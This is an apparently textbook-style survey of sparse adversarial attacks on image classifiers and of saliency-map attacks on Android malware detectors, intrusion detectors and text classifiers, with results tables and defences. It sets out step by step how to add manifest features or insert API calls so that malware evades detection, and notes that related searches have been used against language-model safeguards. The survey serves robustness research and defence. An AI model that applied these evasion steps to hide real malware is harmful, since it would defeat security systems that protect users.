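For colour images, some researchers count every changed colour value, while others count a pixel once however many of its three values change. A limit of 20 pixels allows up to 60 changed values, so results under the two counts aren't directly comparable.

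### Why the L0 distance is difficult

PGD works well for the L-infinity and L2 distances partly because the allowed perturbations form a convex set: any point on the line between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. The L0 distance lacks this property. If an attacker may change only one pixel, raising either of two pixels by 1 is allowed, but the point halfway between these two changes raises both pixels by 0.5, which breaks the limit. An attack therefore can't move gradually from one choice of pixels to another. It also can't try every choice, because a CIFAR-10 image has more than 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 pixels. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in general.

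The other difficulty is the size of each change. An L0 budget limits how many pixels change but not by how much, so attackers usually push the chosen pixels to an extreme value. As in JSMA, derivatives can't reliably predict the effect of such a large change.

### One pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often changing a single pixel is enough to fool a network. Their attack uses differential evolution, a search method that needs the network's output probabilities but not its gradients. Each candidate solution consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and makes 400 new ones in each generation by combining existing ones. A new candidate replaces its parent if it gives the target class a higher probability, and the search runs for at most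 100 generations.

On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled three networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the images they classified correctly. The paper's headline figure of 68.36% comes from a noisier version of the dataset, in a test that also included images the networks already misclassified. On the noisier images, changing a pixel at random had success rates of 49.70% and 41.72% on two of the networks, but only 15.57% on the third. Su and colleagues argued from these results that many tiny changes adding up, as in the linearity hypothesis, may not be necessary to explain why networks are so sensitive.

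### Making gradient attacks sparse

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) replaced the L0 distance with the L1 distance, which is convex but still favours a few large changes. The attack uses DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary between two classes and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes the input with the largest weight until the image reaches this flat boundary. If that input reaches the limit of its range first, the attack moves on to the input with the next largest weight. For example, suppose four inputs have weights 4, 2, −2 and 1, all start at 0.5, and the score has to rise by 2.5. The attack raises the first input by 0.5 to its maximum of 1, which adds 2 to the score, and the second by 0.25, which adds the remaining 0.5. Real boundaries are curved, so the attack repeats these steps until the class changes.

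An attack has to keep pixel values within the valid range during the search, because clipping them afterwards can make it fail. When Modas and colleagues ran a plain L1 version of DeepFool on an ImageNet network, it succeeded almost every time while changing 0.037% of the pixels. But many of the changed pixels had impossible values, and clipping them to the valid range cut the success rate to 13%.

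On MNIST, SparseFool changed a median of 1.66% of the pixels, compared with 4.85% for JSMA. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the medians were 1.07% and 1.27% for SparseFool and 2.25% and 3.91% for JSMA. SparseFool was 5 to 18 times faster. The comparison is slightly unfair to JSMA, which had to target a random class although any error counted as a success. On ImageNet, SparseFool fooled four networks on every image by changing between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels.

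Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted PGD more directly. Their PGD0 takes an ordinary gradient step on every pixel, keeps the k largest changes and resets all the other pixels to their original values. They also introduced CornerSearch, which uses no gradients. It sets each pixel in turn to the eight most extreme colours, ranks these changes by their effect on the network's scores, and tests random combinations of the best ones. In effect, CornerSearch builds a saliency map from measured effects instead of derivatives. It changed far fewer pixels than JSMA on the same networks:

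| Attack | Uses gradients | Mean pixels, MNIST | Mean pixels, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Yes | 83.9 | 54.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | Yes | 46.0 | 16.6 |
| SparseFool | Yes | 19.4 | 16.1 |
| CornerSearch | No | 9.2 | 2.8 |

CornerSearch failed on 2.6% of the MNIST images, partly because it could change at most 50 pixels. It also needs many queries, with the first stage alone taking about 400,000 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

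Gradient attacks could also make a network look far more robust than it was. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network adversarially trained for the L-infinity distance. When attacks could change at most 15 pixels, its robust accuracy was 96.0% against SparseFool and 60.0% against PGD0, but 0.0% against CornerSearch.

### Random swaps

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much more query-efficient search that doesn't use gradients. The attack starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of these pixels, changes the same number of others, and keeps the swap only if the loss falls. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. Unlike JSMA, it can undo an early mistake, because it can restore any pixel it has changed.

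On ImageNet, with a limit of 50 out of 50,176 pixels, the networks' error rates were:

| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified JSMA | White-box | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| Simplified JSMA, estimated gradient | Black-box | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| PGD0 | White-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | Black-box | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | Black-box | 98.2% | 95.8% |

The simplified JSMA computes one gradient of the loss and changes the pixels with the largest gradient values, so it needs neither the search over pairs of pixels nor the derivatives for all 1,000 classes. This makes it feasible to run a test close to the ImageNet one that Carlini and Wagner had considered impossible for the original attack, but the result is poor. The error rates in the table also include images that the networks misclassified before any attack, so the attack itself caused fewer errors than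 those rates imply. It did slightly better with an estimated gradient than with the exact one, an early hint that exact derivatives are a poor guide to the effect of large changes.

### Sigma-zero and Sparse-PGD

Two attacks from 2024 returned to gradients. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed features with a smooth approximation,

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and no change as 0. The attack uses gradient descent to reduce this sum together with the margin. Gradient descent tends to leave many tiny changes behind, so after each step the attack resets every change below a threshold. It raises the threshold while the network is wrong, to make the perturbation sparser, and lowers it while the network is right. In tests on 18 networks, Cinà and colleagues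 found smaller perturbations in less time than with the other sparse attacks they tried.

*Sparse-PGD* (2024) describes a fixed-budget attack that treats choosing pixels and choosing colours as separate problems. It gives every pixel an adjustable selection score and alternates between gradient steps on these scores and on the colours. If it stops making progress, it draws a new set of pixels. Its two versions compute the gradient differently, and neither is better on every network.

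Sparse-AutoAttack, the usual test for L0 robustness, therefore runs both versions and Sparse-RS for up to 10,000 iterations each. It combines their results as AutoAttack does.

### How well gradients predict the effect of a pixel

JSMA assumes that derivatives show which pixels to change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests this assumption and uses the results to design a new attack. It begins with a limit on the error of the gradient's prediction for a single pixel:

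|Δm − g · v| ≤ λC / 2.

Here v is the change to the pixel's colour values, g is the gradient of the margin with respect to those values, and Δm is the true change in the margin. C is the number of colour values, usually 3. The constant λ (lambda) measures how quickly the gradient can change as the pixel changes.

The bound comes from considering a steady change of the pixel from its old colour to its new one. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most λ · t · |v|, where |v| is the Euclidean length of the full colour change. Over the whole path, the resulting errors add up to at most λ|v|² / 2. No colour value can change by more than 1, so |v|² is at most C.

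If λ is 0.2 and C is 3, the error is at most 0.3. If the predicted fall in the margin is 0.5, the margin must then fall by at least 0.2, but if the predicted fall is only 0.1, the margin could rise by as much as 0.2. For a change of only 8/255 in each colour value, the maximum error is about a thousand times smaller.

Nobody knows λ for a real network, so the paper measures the errors directly. It runs a search that swaps pixels, stops it before step 1,000, and computes the true effect of changing each remaining pixel. It then compares these effects with the gradient's predictions. It also tests predictions of how much the attack would lose by restoring each changed pixel. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

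| Networks | Size of the effect of a new pixel | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained on sparse attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
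| Four robust ImageNet networks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

JSMA takes its pixels from the top of the ranking, which can be especially misleading. On one robust ImageNet network, the gradient predicted that changing each of the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but the changes raised it by 0.053.

Gradients were much better at identifying which changed pixels to restore, at least on ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack ranks pixels for removal in nearly the same way, which may be one reason it needed fewer pixels than JSMA. But the correlation was only 0.14 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which most closely resembles the networks used to compare the two attacks.

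The most reliable information was the sign of the gradient at a single pixel, which shows whether to raise or lower each colour value. Following the signs gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On the two networks trained on sparse attacks, the signs did no better than guessing.

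These measurements come from images on which the attack had already failed for hundreds of steps, with a full set of pixels changed, whereas JSMA starts from an unaltered image. Gradients were more helpful earlier in the search. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, gradient-guided swaps lowered the loss 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random swaps before step 100, but by step 1,000 the ratio had fallen to between 2.1 and 4.6.

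### Gradient-guided random search

The new attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), combines the swaps of Sparse-RS with suggestions from the gradient:

1. Set k random pixels to random colours, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Draw some unchanged pixels at random, favouring those that the gradient predicts would lower the margin most.
3. Draw the same number of changed pixels to restore, favouring those that seem to contribute least.
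4. Set the new pixels to the extreme colours given by the signs of the gradient.
5. Keep the swap only if the margin really falls. Otherwise go back to the previous image, and don't try the same pixels again until a swap succeeds.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 draw pixels with probability proportional to exp(z / T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's score exceeds the average. The temperature T is 4 for adding pixels and 1 for restoring them. A pixel two standard deviations above average is only 1.6 times as likely as an average one to be added, but 7.4 times as likely to be restored. The attack thus relies less on the ranking for additions, which is the less reliable of the two. JSMA always takes the top-scoring pixels, which corresponds to a temperature close to zero.

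*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simplified model to illustrate the value of the fifth step. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and that an attack changing 20 pixels at a time succeeds only if at least 10 of them are helpful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step needs on the order of 70 million steps. An attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps only the swaps that improve the result needs about 300 steps.

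### Results on 18 settings

The paper tests GRS on 13 combinations of CIFAR-10 network and pixel limit, and on five ImageNet networks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent after 10,000 steps, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The limit is 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet unless noted. For Sparse-PGD, the table gives the result of the better of the two versions, and "ensemble" means sparse-AutoAttack. The surnames identify the researchers who trained each robust network.

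| Network | GreedyPixel | Sigma-zero | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 5 pixels | 61.1 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 10 pixels | 36.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, Gowal | 49.3 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, Sehwag | 50.5 | 23.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, Cui | 48.6 | 20.1 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
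| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, Wang | 48.2 | 18.8 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, Debenedetti | 60.9 | 28.3 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, Rade | 58.0 | 31.3 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, Sehwag | 58.4 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, Wang | 69.4 | 37.1 | 10.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, Rebuffi | 63.1 | 35.4 | 15.4 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
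| CIFAR-10, sparse training (sAT) | 73.5 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse training (sTRADES) | 83.3 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 42.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, Salman (ResNet-18) | 19.0 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, Salman (ResNet-50) | 34.1 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, Wong | 31.5 | 6.9 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
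| ImageNet, L-infinity, Debenedetti | 58.6 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

GRS was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble on eight settings, level with it on nine and significantly weaker on one, the L2 network by Sehwag and colleagues. It also used less than half the computation of a full run of the ensemble.

GreedyPixel, from 2025, is the attack in the table closest to JSMA. It ranks the pixels once, by their gradients at the original image, and changes them one at a time in that order. It did worst on most of the networks, although the test limited how many pixels it could change by cutting its list short. Sigma-zero was also at a disadvantage, because it minimises the number of changed features, while the test counted pixels. PGD0, which the table omits, failed on 15% to 30% of images on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and on 27% to 55% on ImageNet.

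GRS benefited most from checking every step against the true loss. When it accepted every swap, as Sparse-PGD does, it failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more images in the ten settings tested. Using gradients to choose pixels helped far less. In an earlier version of GRS, choosing pixels uniformly at random raised the failure rate by only 0.5 to 1.3 points on five CIFAR-10 settings, and choosing colours at random raised it by 0.9 to 2.5 points. JSMA uses gradients to choose pixels, where they help least, and never checks whether a change has worked before making the next one.

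The ensemble was also stronger than GRS on the ordinary ImageNet network with 100 pixels (0.3% robust accuracy against 0.9%), and in one of three runs with 50. The developers chose three of GRS's settings by comparing variants on two of the ImageNet networks, though on separate images, and the settings also helped on the other three. GRS needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS when the attacker sees only scores. It also misses some adversarial examples, since running it together with the ensemble lowered robust accuracy on the sTRADES network to 56.3%. The paper doesn't fully explain why GRS succeeds on that network, where the gradient was misleading at every step measured.

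### Defences against sparse attacks

Adversarial training against L-infinity or L2 changes gives little protection against sparse attacks. The nine networks trained this way kept at most 11.8% accuracy against GRS with 20 pixels. Training on sparse examples helps more. In 2019, Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD0 examples, which raised its accuracy against CornerSearch with 10 pixels from 2.2% to 46.0% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 88.38% to 82.31%.

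The sAT and sTRADES networks were later trained on examples from Sparse-PGD, with up to 120 changed pixels. They are by far the most robust networks in the table, but much less robust than they appear when tested with Sparse-PGD. On the sTRADES network, Sparse-PGD leaves 80.5% of images unbroken, while GRS leaves 58.0%. On the sAT network, the earlier version of GRS reduced accuracy to 71.2% with 5 pixels, 45.9% with 15 and 19.7% with 30, which is a quarter of the maximum used in training. Training against a gradient-based attack seems to have made the networks more robust but also made their gradients misleading, much as FGSM training once did.

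A certified defence avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on any particular attack. In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed randomised ablation, which resembles randomised smoothing but hides pixels instead of adding noise. The network classifies many small random selections of an image's pixels, and the defence returns the most common label. An attacker can influence only the selections that contain an altered pixel.

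Suppose that the network sees 50 of 1,024 pixels each time and that the attacker changes 5. The chance that a selection avoids all five is

(974/1024) · (973/1023) · (972/1022) · (971/1021) · (970/1020) ≈ 0.78.

The attacker can therefore change at most 22% of the votes. If the correct class had more than 72% of them, it keeps more than half, no matter which pixels the attacker changes or what colours they become. Showing the network fewer pixels strengthens this guarantee but makes the image harder to recognise. As with randomised smoothing, the defender has to estimate the vote from a sample. Jia and colleagues extended L0 certificates to a network's top few predictions in 2022.

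### L1 and grouped perturbations

L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes on a few features, but recent work suggests that they don't have to. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) limits how much an attack can change each feature. The L1 budget on CIFAR-10 was 4, enough to change four features completely. With a limit of 32/255 per feature, an attack has to spread that budget over at least 32 features.

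For all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network tested, Shirian and colleagues found a cap of 32/255 or less that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate, with a median of 97%. The attack had to account for the cap during its search, because clipping a finished perturbation lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points more. SparseFool addresses the same problem. Results under a cap varied more for adversarially trained networks. Success under an L1 limit is therefore weak evidence that a network is vulnerable to changes in only a few pixels.

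Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, studied the family (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which includes distances between L1 (p = 1) and L2 (p = 2). For each network and dataset, they adjusted the budget so that every attack reduced accuracy to a third of its original level. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations, though the best value depended on the network and the dataset. Their sparsity measures give little weight to very small changes, so a perturbation can score as sparse even if it changes every pixel.

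Grouped attacks limit the number of regions that change, not the number of scattered pixels. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, divide the image into overlapping groups of neighbouring pixels and give each group the penalty

1 − exp(−Σᵢ δᵢ² / 2σ²),

where the sum covers the changes within the group. The penalty is zero if nothing in the group changes and approaches 1 once any pixel changes noticeably. Further changes to the same group then cost almost nothing, so the attack tends to fill a few regions.

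Heshmati and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on every image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also use it to find the regions a network's decision depends on. On robust networks, the attack can replace important parts of an object with features of the target class. If a person would also see the new class, the changed image explains the network's decision but is no longer an adversarial example.

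## Saliency-map attacks on malware, network traffic and text

An attacker can alter a photograph by changing a few pixels a lot or all of them a little, but many other kinds of data can't be changed a little. An Android app either asks for permission to use the camera or it doesn't, and replacing one word with another is also an all-or-nothing change. FGSM with a limit of 0.1 could change the camera permission from 0 to 0.1, but only 0 and 1 are valid. JSMA suits such data much better because it picks a few features and changes each as far as it can go.

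When every feature is 0 or 1, each change has a size of 1, so the L0 and L1 distances both equal the number of changed features, and the L2 distance is the square root of that number. The L-infinity distance is 1 as soon as anything changes, so it can't serve as a limit. An altered malicious program must still run and do its damage, but it doesn't have to look the same to a person.

### Android malware

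Seven months after JSMA was published, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted it to malware in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. They trained networks on DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious Android apps. DREBIN describes each app with 545,333 binary features, such as the permissions the app requests and the web addresses in its code, but the average app has only 48 of them.

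The attack only adds features, because removing one could break the program. It adds only features that appear in the manifest, the file in which every app lists its components and permissions, because an extra line there doesn't interfere with the code. This leaves about 234,000 features to choose from. The attack may add at most 20, which would bring the average malicious app from 62 features to 82, still an ordinary number for malware.

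The attack works as follows:

1. Compute the derivative of the "harmless" probability with respect to every feature.
2. Find the manifest feature with the largest derivative among those the app lacks. Give up if no derivative is positive.
3. Add this feature and classify the app again.
4. Repeat until the network classifies the app as harmless or the attack has added 20 features.

This attack is a much simpler version of JSMA. It uses class probabilities, so the saliency score reduces to the derivative of the target class's probability. It also adds one feature at a time, which avoids searching about 27 billion feature pairs.

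Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 networks, which differed in their hidden layers and in the share of malware in each training batch. These are some of the results:

| Units in the hidden layers | Malware in training batches | Malware missed before the attack | Attack success | Average features added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 30% | 9.7% | 63.1% | 14.5 |
| 200 and 200 | 40% | 8.1% | 64.0% | 14.8 |
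| 200 and 200 | 50% | 6.4% | 69.4% | 13.5 |
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 7.3% | 84.1% | 11.5 |
| 200 and 10 | 40% | 10.8% | 35.3% | 17.8 |

The success rate counts only malware that the network had detected before the attack. Grosse and colleagues report a minimum of 50%, but three of their networks fell below that. Most rates are well below JSMA's 97.10% on handwritten digits. They attribute this gap to the restrictions on what the attack may change. Even so, about a dozen extra lines in a manifest were usually enough to hide a malicious app from a detector with well over 90% accuracy.

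The first defence tried was to give the detector fewer features, which mostly made it easier to fool. When it used only manifest features, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. Each remaining feature had more influence on the result, and the attacker could add any of them.

Defensive distillation seemed to help, reducing the attack's success rate to 38.5% in the best case, although the detector then missed more malware. Part of the improvement may be gradient masking, because the attack uses the derivatives of probabilities, which can vanish in distilled networks.

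The last defence was to continue training the network on a small number of adversarial examples. For one network, training on 100 examples cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but training on 250 raised it to 79%. In the main experiment, the attack had a 63% success rate against a network of the same design, so differences of this size may be mostly due to chance. Grosse and colleagues made the examples only once, whereas adversarial training keeps making new ones as the network trains.

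### From altered features to working programs

Grosse and colleagues tested the detector on altered lists of features without rebuilding the apps, which is called a feature-space attack. A problem-space attack has to produce a real object, such as a program that runs or packets that a network will carry, and the detector must still misclassify it after extracting its features. Problem-space attacks are harder because many combinations of features don't correspond to any real program.

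In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) carried out both kinds of attack on detectors that watch a program run. These detectors use recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to examine the program's API calls (its requests to the operating system). The attacker may insert harmless calls but can't delete any that the malware needs. Tarallo's attack is named after FGSM but, like JSMA, makes one change at a time. It uses the gradient to choose a position in the sequence, then inserts the call that best matches the gradient's signs.

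In feature space, Digregorio and colleagues compared it with an earlier gradient attack by Rosenberg and colleagues and with random insertions. On one set of Windows malware, the success rates depended on how much longer the sequence could become:

| Extra calls allowed | Tarallo | Earlier gradient attack | Random insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.4% | 64.9% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 98.4% | 85.6% | 36.7% |
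| 70% | 98.6% | 92.6% | 70.2% |

Tarallo inserted 27 calls on average and the earlier attack 202.

For the problem-space test, Digregorio and colleagues modified the programs and ran them again. The same program can make different calls each time, depending on the state of the computer and the network, so a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next. Their better method records several runs, finds insertions that work for one, applies them to the others, and continues until the detector classifies all the recorded runs as harmless. With up to 20% extra calls, 837 of 1,120 new runs (75%) evaded the detector. Their headline success rate of 99% in the problem space comes from a subgroup in which 72 of 73 runs evaded the detector.

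The modified malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. Digregorio and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because ordinary variation between runs may have caused some of the differences.

### Impossible traffic

A feature-space attack on network traffic can easily produce a record of a connection that couldn't exist. Suppose a detector uses one feature for each protocol, and a connection has TCP set to 1 and UDP set to 0. Other features record 10 packets with an average size of 100 bytes and a total of 1,000 bytes. If UDP has the highest saliency score, the attack might set it to 1, and the record would then describe a connection that uses both protocols at once. If the attack also raises the average packet size to 500 bytes, the 10 packets should contain 5,000 bytes, but the recorded total is still 1,000. The detector may classify this record as harmless, but nobody can send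 the traffic it describes.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much such errors matter. They used HopSkipJump to attack an intrusion detector made of decision trees, on 1,000 records with four features: the protocol, the state of the connection, the number of bytes sent and the longest gap between packets. HopSkipJump uses only the detector's predictions and, like an unmodified JSMA, takes no account of what the features mean. It changed 81.8% of the detector's predictions, but it gave the connection-state features values of up to 247,739, although each can only be 0 or 1.

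When Silva and colleagues rounded the results to valid values, the rate fell to 42.9%. They rounded only after the attack had finished, so an attack that kept values valid throughout might do better. A2PM, which was designed for tables and uses value ranges and combinations found in real data, changed 89.2% of predictions. It took 0.17 seconds for all the records, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes.

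An attack that ignores the constraints can therefore lead an evaluator to overestimate the danger by counting impossible records as successes. But an evaluator who discards those records and tries nothing else may miss a simpler, valid attack. The study didn't check relationships between features, such as the one between packet size and total bytes, so even the records it counted as valid might not correspond to real traffic.

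### Constrained versions of JSMA

Tabular data such as spreadsheets, medical records and loan applications raise the same problems as network records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) covers 53 papers describing 61 attacks on such data. Of the 19 attacks that relied mainly on gradients, 13 adapted a method designed for images, usually JSMA, PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack.

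The adaptations have to respect several kinds of rule. Some features, such as a date of birth, can't change at all. Others accept only certain values, and some depend on each other. For example, a person's total debt must equal the sum of their individual debts. Fixed features are easy to handle in JSMA, because the attack can leave them out of its search. Dependencies are harder, because changing one feature may require changing several others.

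Dyrmishi and colleagues describe three ways to build such rules into a saliency attack:

- Adaptive JSMA (2020) divides features into primary and secondary ones and rules out changes that would violate a protocol or a relationship. Once a connection uses TCP, for example, the attack can no longer choose features that only UDP connections have.
- Latent JSMA (2020) first converts a mixture of categories and numbers into a continuous representation. It runs the attack there and then converts the result back into valid values.
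- A method from 2021 combines JSMA with PGD and learns the constraints from data. A logic solver then moves each altered record to one that satisfies them, while keeping the number of changed features small.

A valid record with few changes may still not be an adversarial example. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, but a bank would have good reason to reach a different decision. A person would usually give the same answer for two images that are a small distance apart, but with tabular data, someone who understands the data has to check whether the answer should stay the same.

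### Tests on industrial systems and intrusion detectors

Many studies of network attacks don't report whether they made such checks. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, review several that used JSMA against intrusion detectors. One made adversarial examples on a neural network and transferred them to decision trees in an industrial control system, but didn't address whether the altered traffic was still meaningful. Adaptive JSMA included protocol rules, but Ennaji and colleagues found the description of how it enforced them unclear.

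In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), Mustafa, Khan and colleagues used JSMA to make training data for detectors rather than to evade them. They used readings from 51 sensors and actuators in a small water-treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research. They made 112,480 JSMA examples from recordings of 36 attacks on the plant and added them to 410,400 readings from normal operation. They then trained three detectors on the combined data and tested them on the original attack recordings.

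The best detector had 95% accuracy but caught only 63% of the attack readings (34,060 of 53,900). A random forest caught none and still had 88% accuracy, because 88% of the test readings were normal. The JSMA examples were altered versions of readings from the same recordings, although Mustafa and colleagues describe the attacks as unseen. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the detectors would handle a new attack. Mustafa and colleagues also claim that JSMA examples greatly reduce detection, but they report no evasion rate.

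In a larger comparison, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) used JSMA and seven other attacks to make adversarial examples on one neural network, then tested them on 15 detectors, including that network. The data came from 6.3 million records of network traffic, 18% of them malicious. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool were the most successful, with median success rates between 82% and 88%. JSMA and the L-infinity version of the Carlini–Wagner attack had the lowest medians. On average, the detectors caught 87% of malicious records before the attacks and 67% once the test included adversarial ones.

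JSMA's poor result agrees with earlier experiments on substitute models for digits, where adversarial examples that changed only a few pixels also transferred badly. But Alatawi altered normalised features rather than packets, which favours attacks that change every feature. FGSM can shift all the features of a record slightly, while a real sender controls only some of them and can't change those independently. The ranking might be very different if each attack had to produce valid traffic.

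Alatawi also trained a group of decision-tree models to sort records into normal, malicious and adversarial. The attacks' average success rate fell to 3%, from a rate the paper gives as 41% in one place and 56% in another. Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded, and ZOO succeeded 27% of the time. However, the models had trained on examples from the same eight attacks, made on the same network. A second classifier identified with 97% accuracy which attack had produced a record, so the attacks evidently leave recognisable patterns. Alatawi didn't test an adaptive attacker, who would try to avoid these patterns.

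### Text

Words are also discrete, but a language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so an attacker can compute derivatives with respect to those numbers. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues extended their Jacobian method to recurrent networks that process text. These networks apply the same layers to each word in turn, so the team unrolled the loop into one long network and computed the derivatives through it.

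The attacker picks a word and computes the Jacobian, which measures how the predicted class's score responds to each number in the word's representation. No real word lies exactly in the direction that lowers the score, so the attacker searches the dictionary for the word whose difference from the original best matches the signs of that direction. The attacker substitutes that word and repeats the process with other words until the prediction changes. This attack uses the Jacobian to choose the replacement word, whereas JSMA uses it to choose which features to change.

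Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Replacing about nine words per review, out of an average of 71, made the network misclassify all of its training reviews. But the attack ignored grammar and meaning. In one negative review, it replaced the first word, "I", with "Excellent", leaving the sentence ungrammatical. If enough words change this way, people may no longer agree on what the reviewer thought, and the text is then no longer an adversarial example.

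Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) made smaller changes in *HotFlip*, which attacks networks that read text one character at a time. Each position in the text has one feature for every possible character. The feature for the actual character is 1 and the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b lowers one feature from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss J is

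∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the features for the two characters at that position. Suppose that the derivative is 0.2 for the current letter, 0.9 for P and 0.5 for t. Changing the letter to P should then raise the loss by about 0.7, and changing it to t by about 0.3, so HotFlip prefers P.

HotFlip ranks every possible character swap with a single gradient computation, covering 95,000 swaps for a text of 1,000 characters and an alphabet of 96. Like JSMA, it changes features in pairs, but it always lowers one and raises the other, so the result is always a valid string of characters, unlike a network record altered to be both TCP and UDP. It can also keep several promising versions of the text at each step, while JSMA keeps only one, which reduces the risk of a bad early choice.

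In one example, HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto. The network's classification changed from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. A reader would see a typing error and still understand the story. Researchers have since used related searches to attack the safeguards of large language models.

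### Whether real attackers compute gradients

In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) question the practical relevance of much of this research. They argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that this rarely involves the mathematics of a neural network. When they examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector, they found simple tricks such as blurred or cropped company logos. They also point out that a real security system contains much more than one model, so an attacker who fools the classifier may still face fixed rules, limits on new accounts or human reviewers. They therefore want researchers to study whole systems and include the attacker's costs in their threat models.

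Ennaji and colleagues make a similar objection about intrusion detectors, whose details are usually known only to the people who run them. They cite interviews in which Microsoft researchers asked 28 organisations about machine-learning security and heard that academic findings were difficult to apply.

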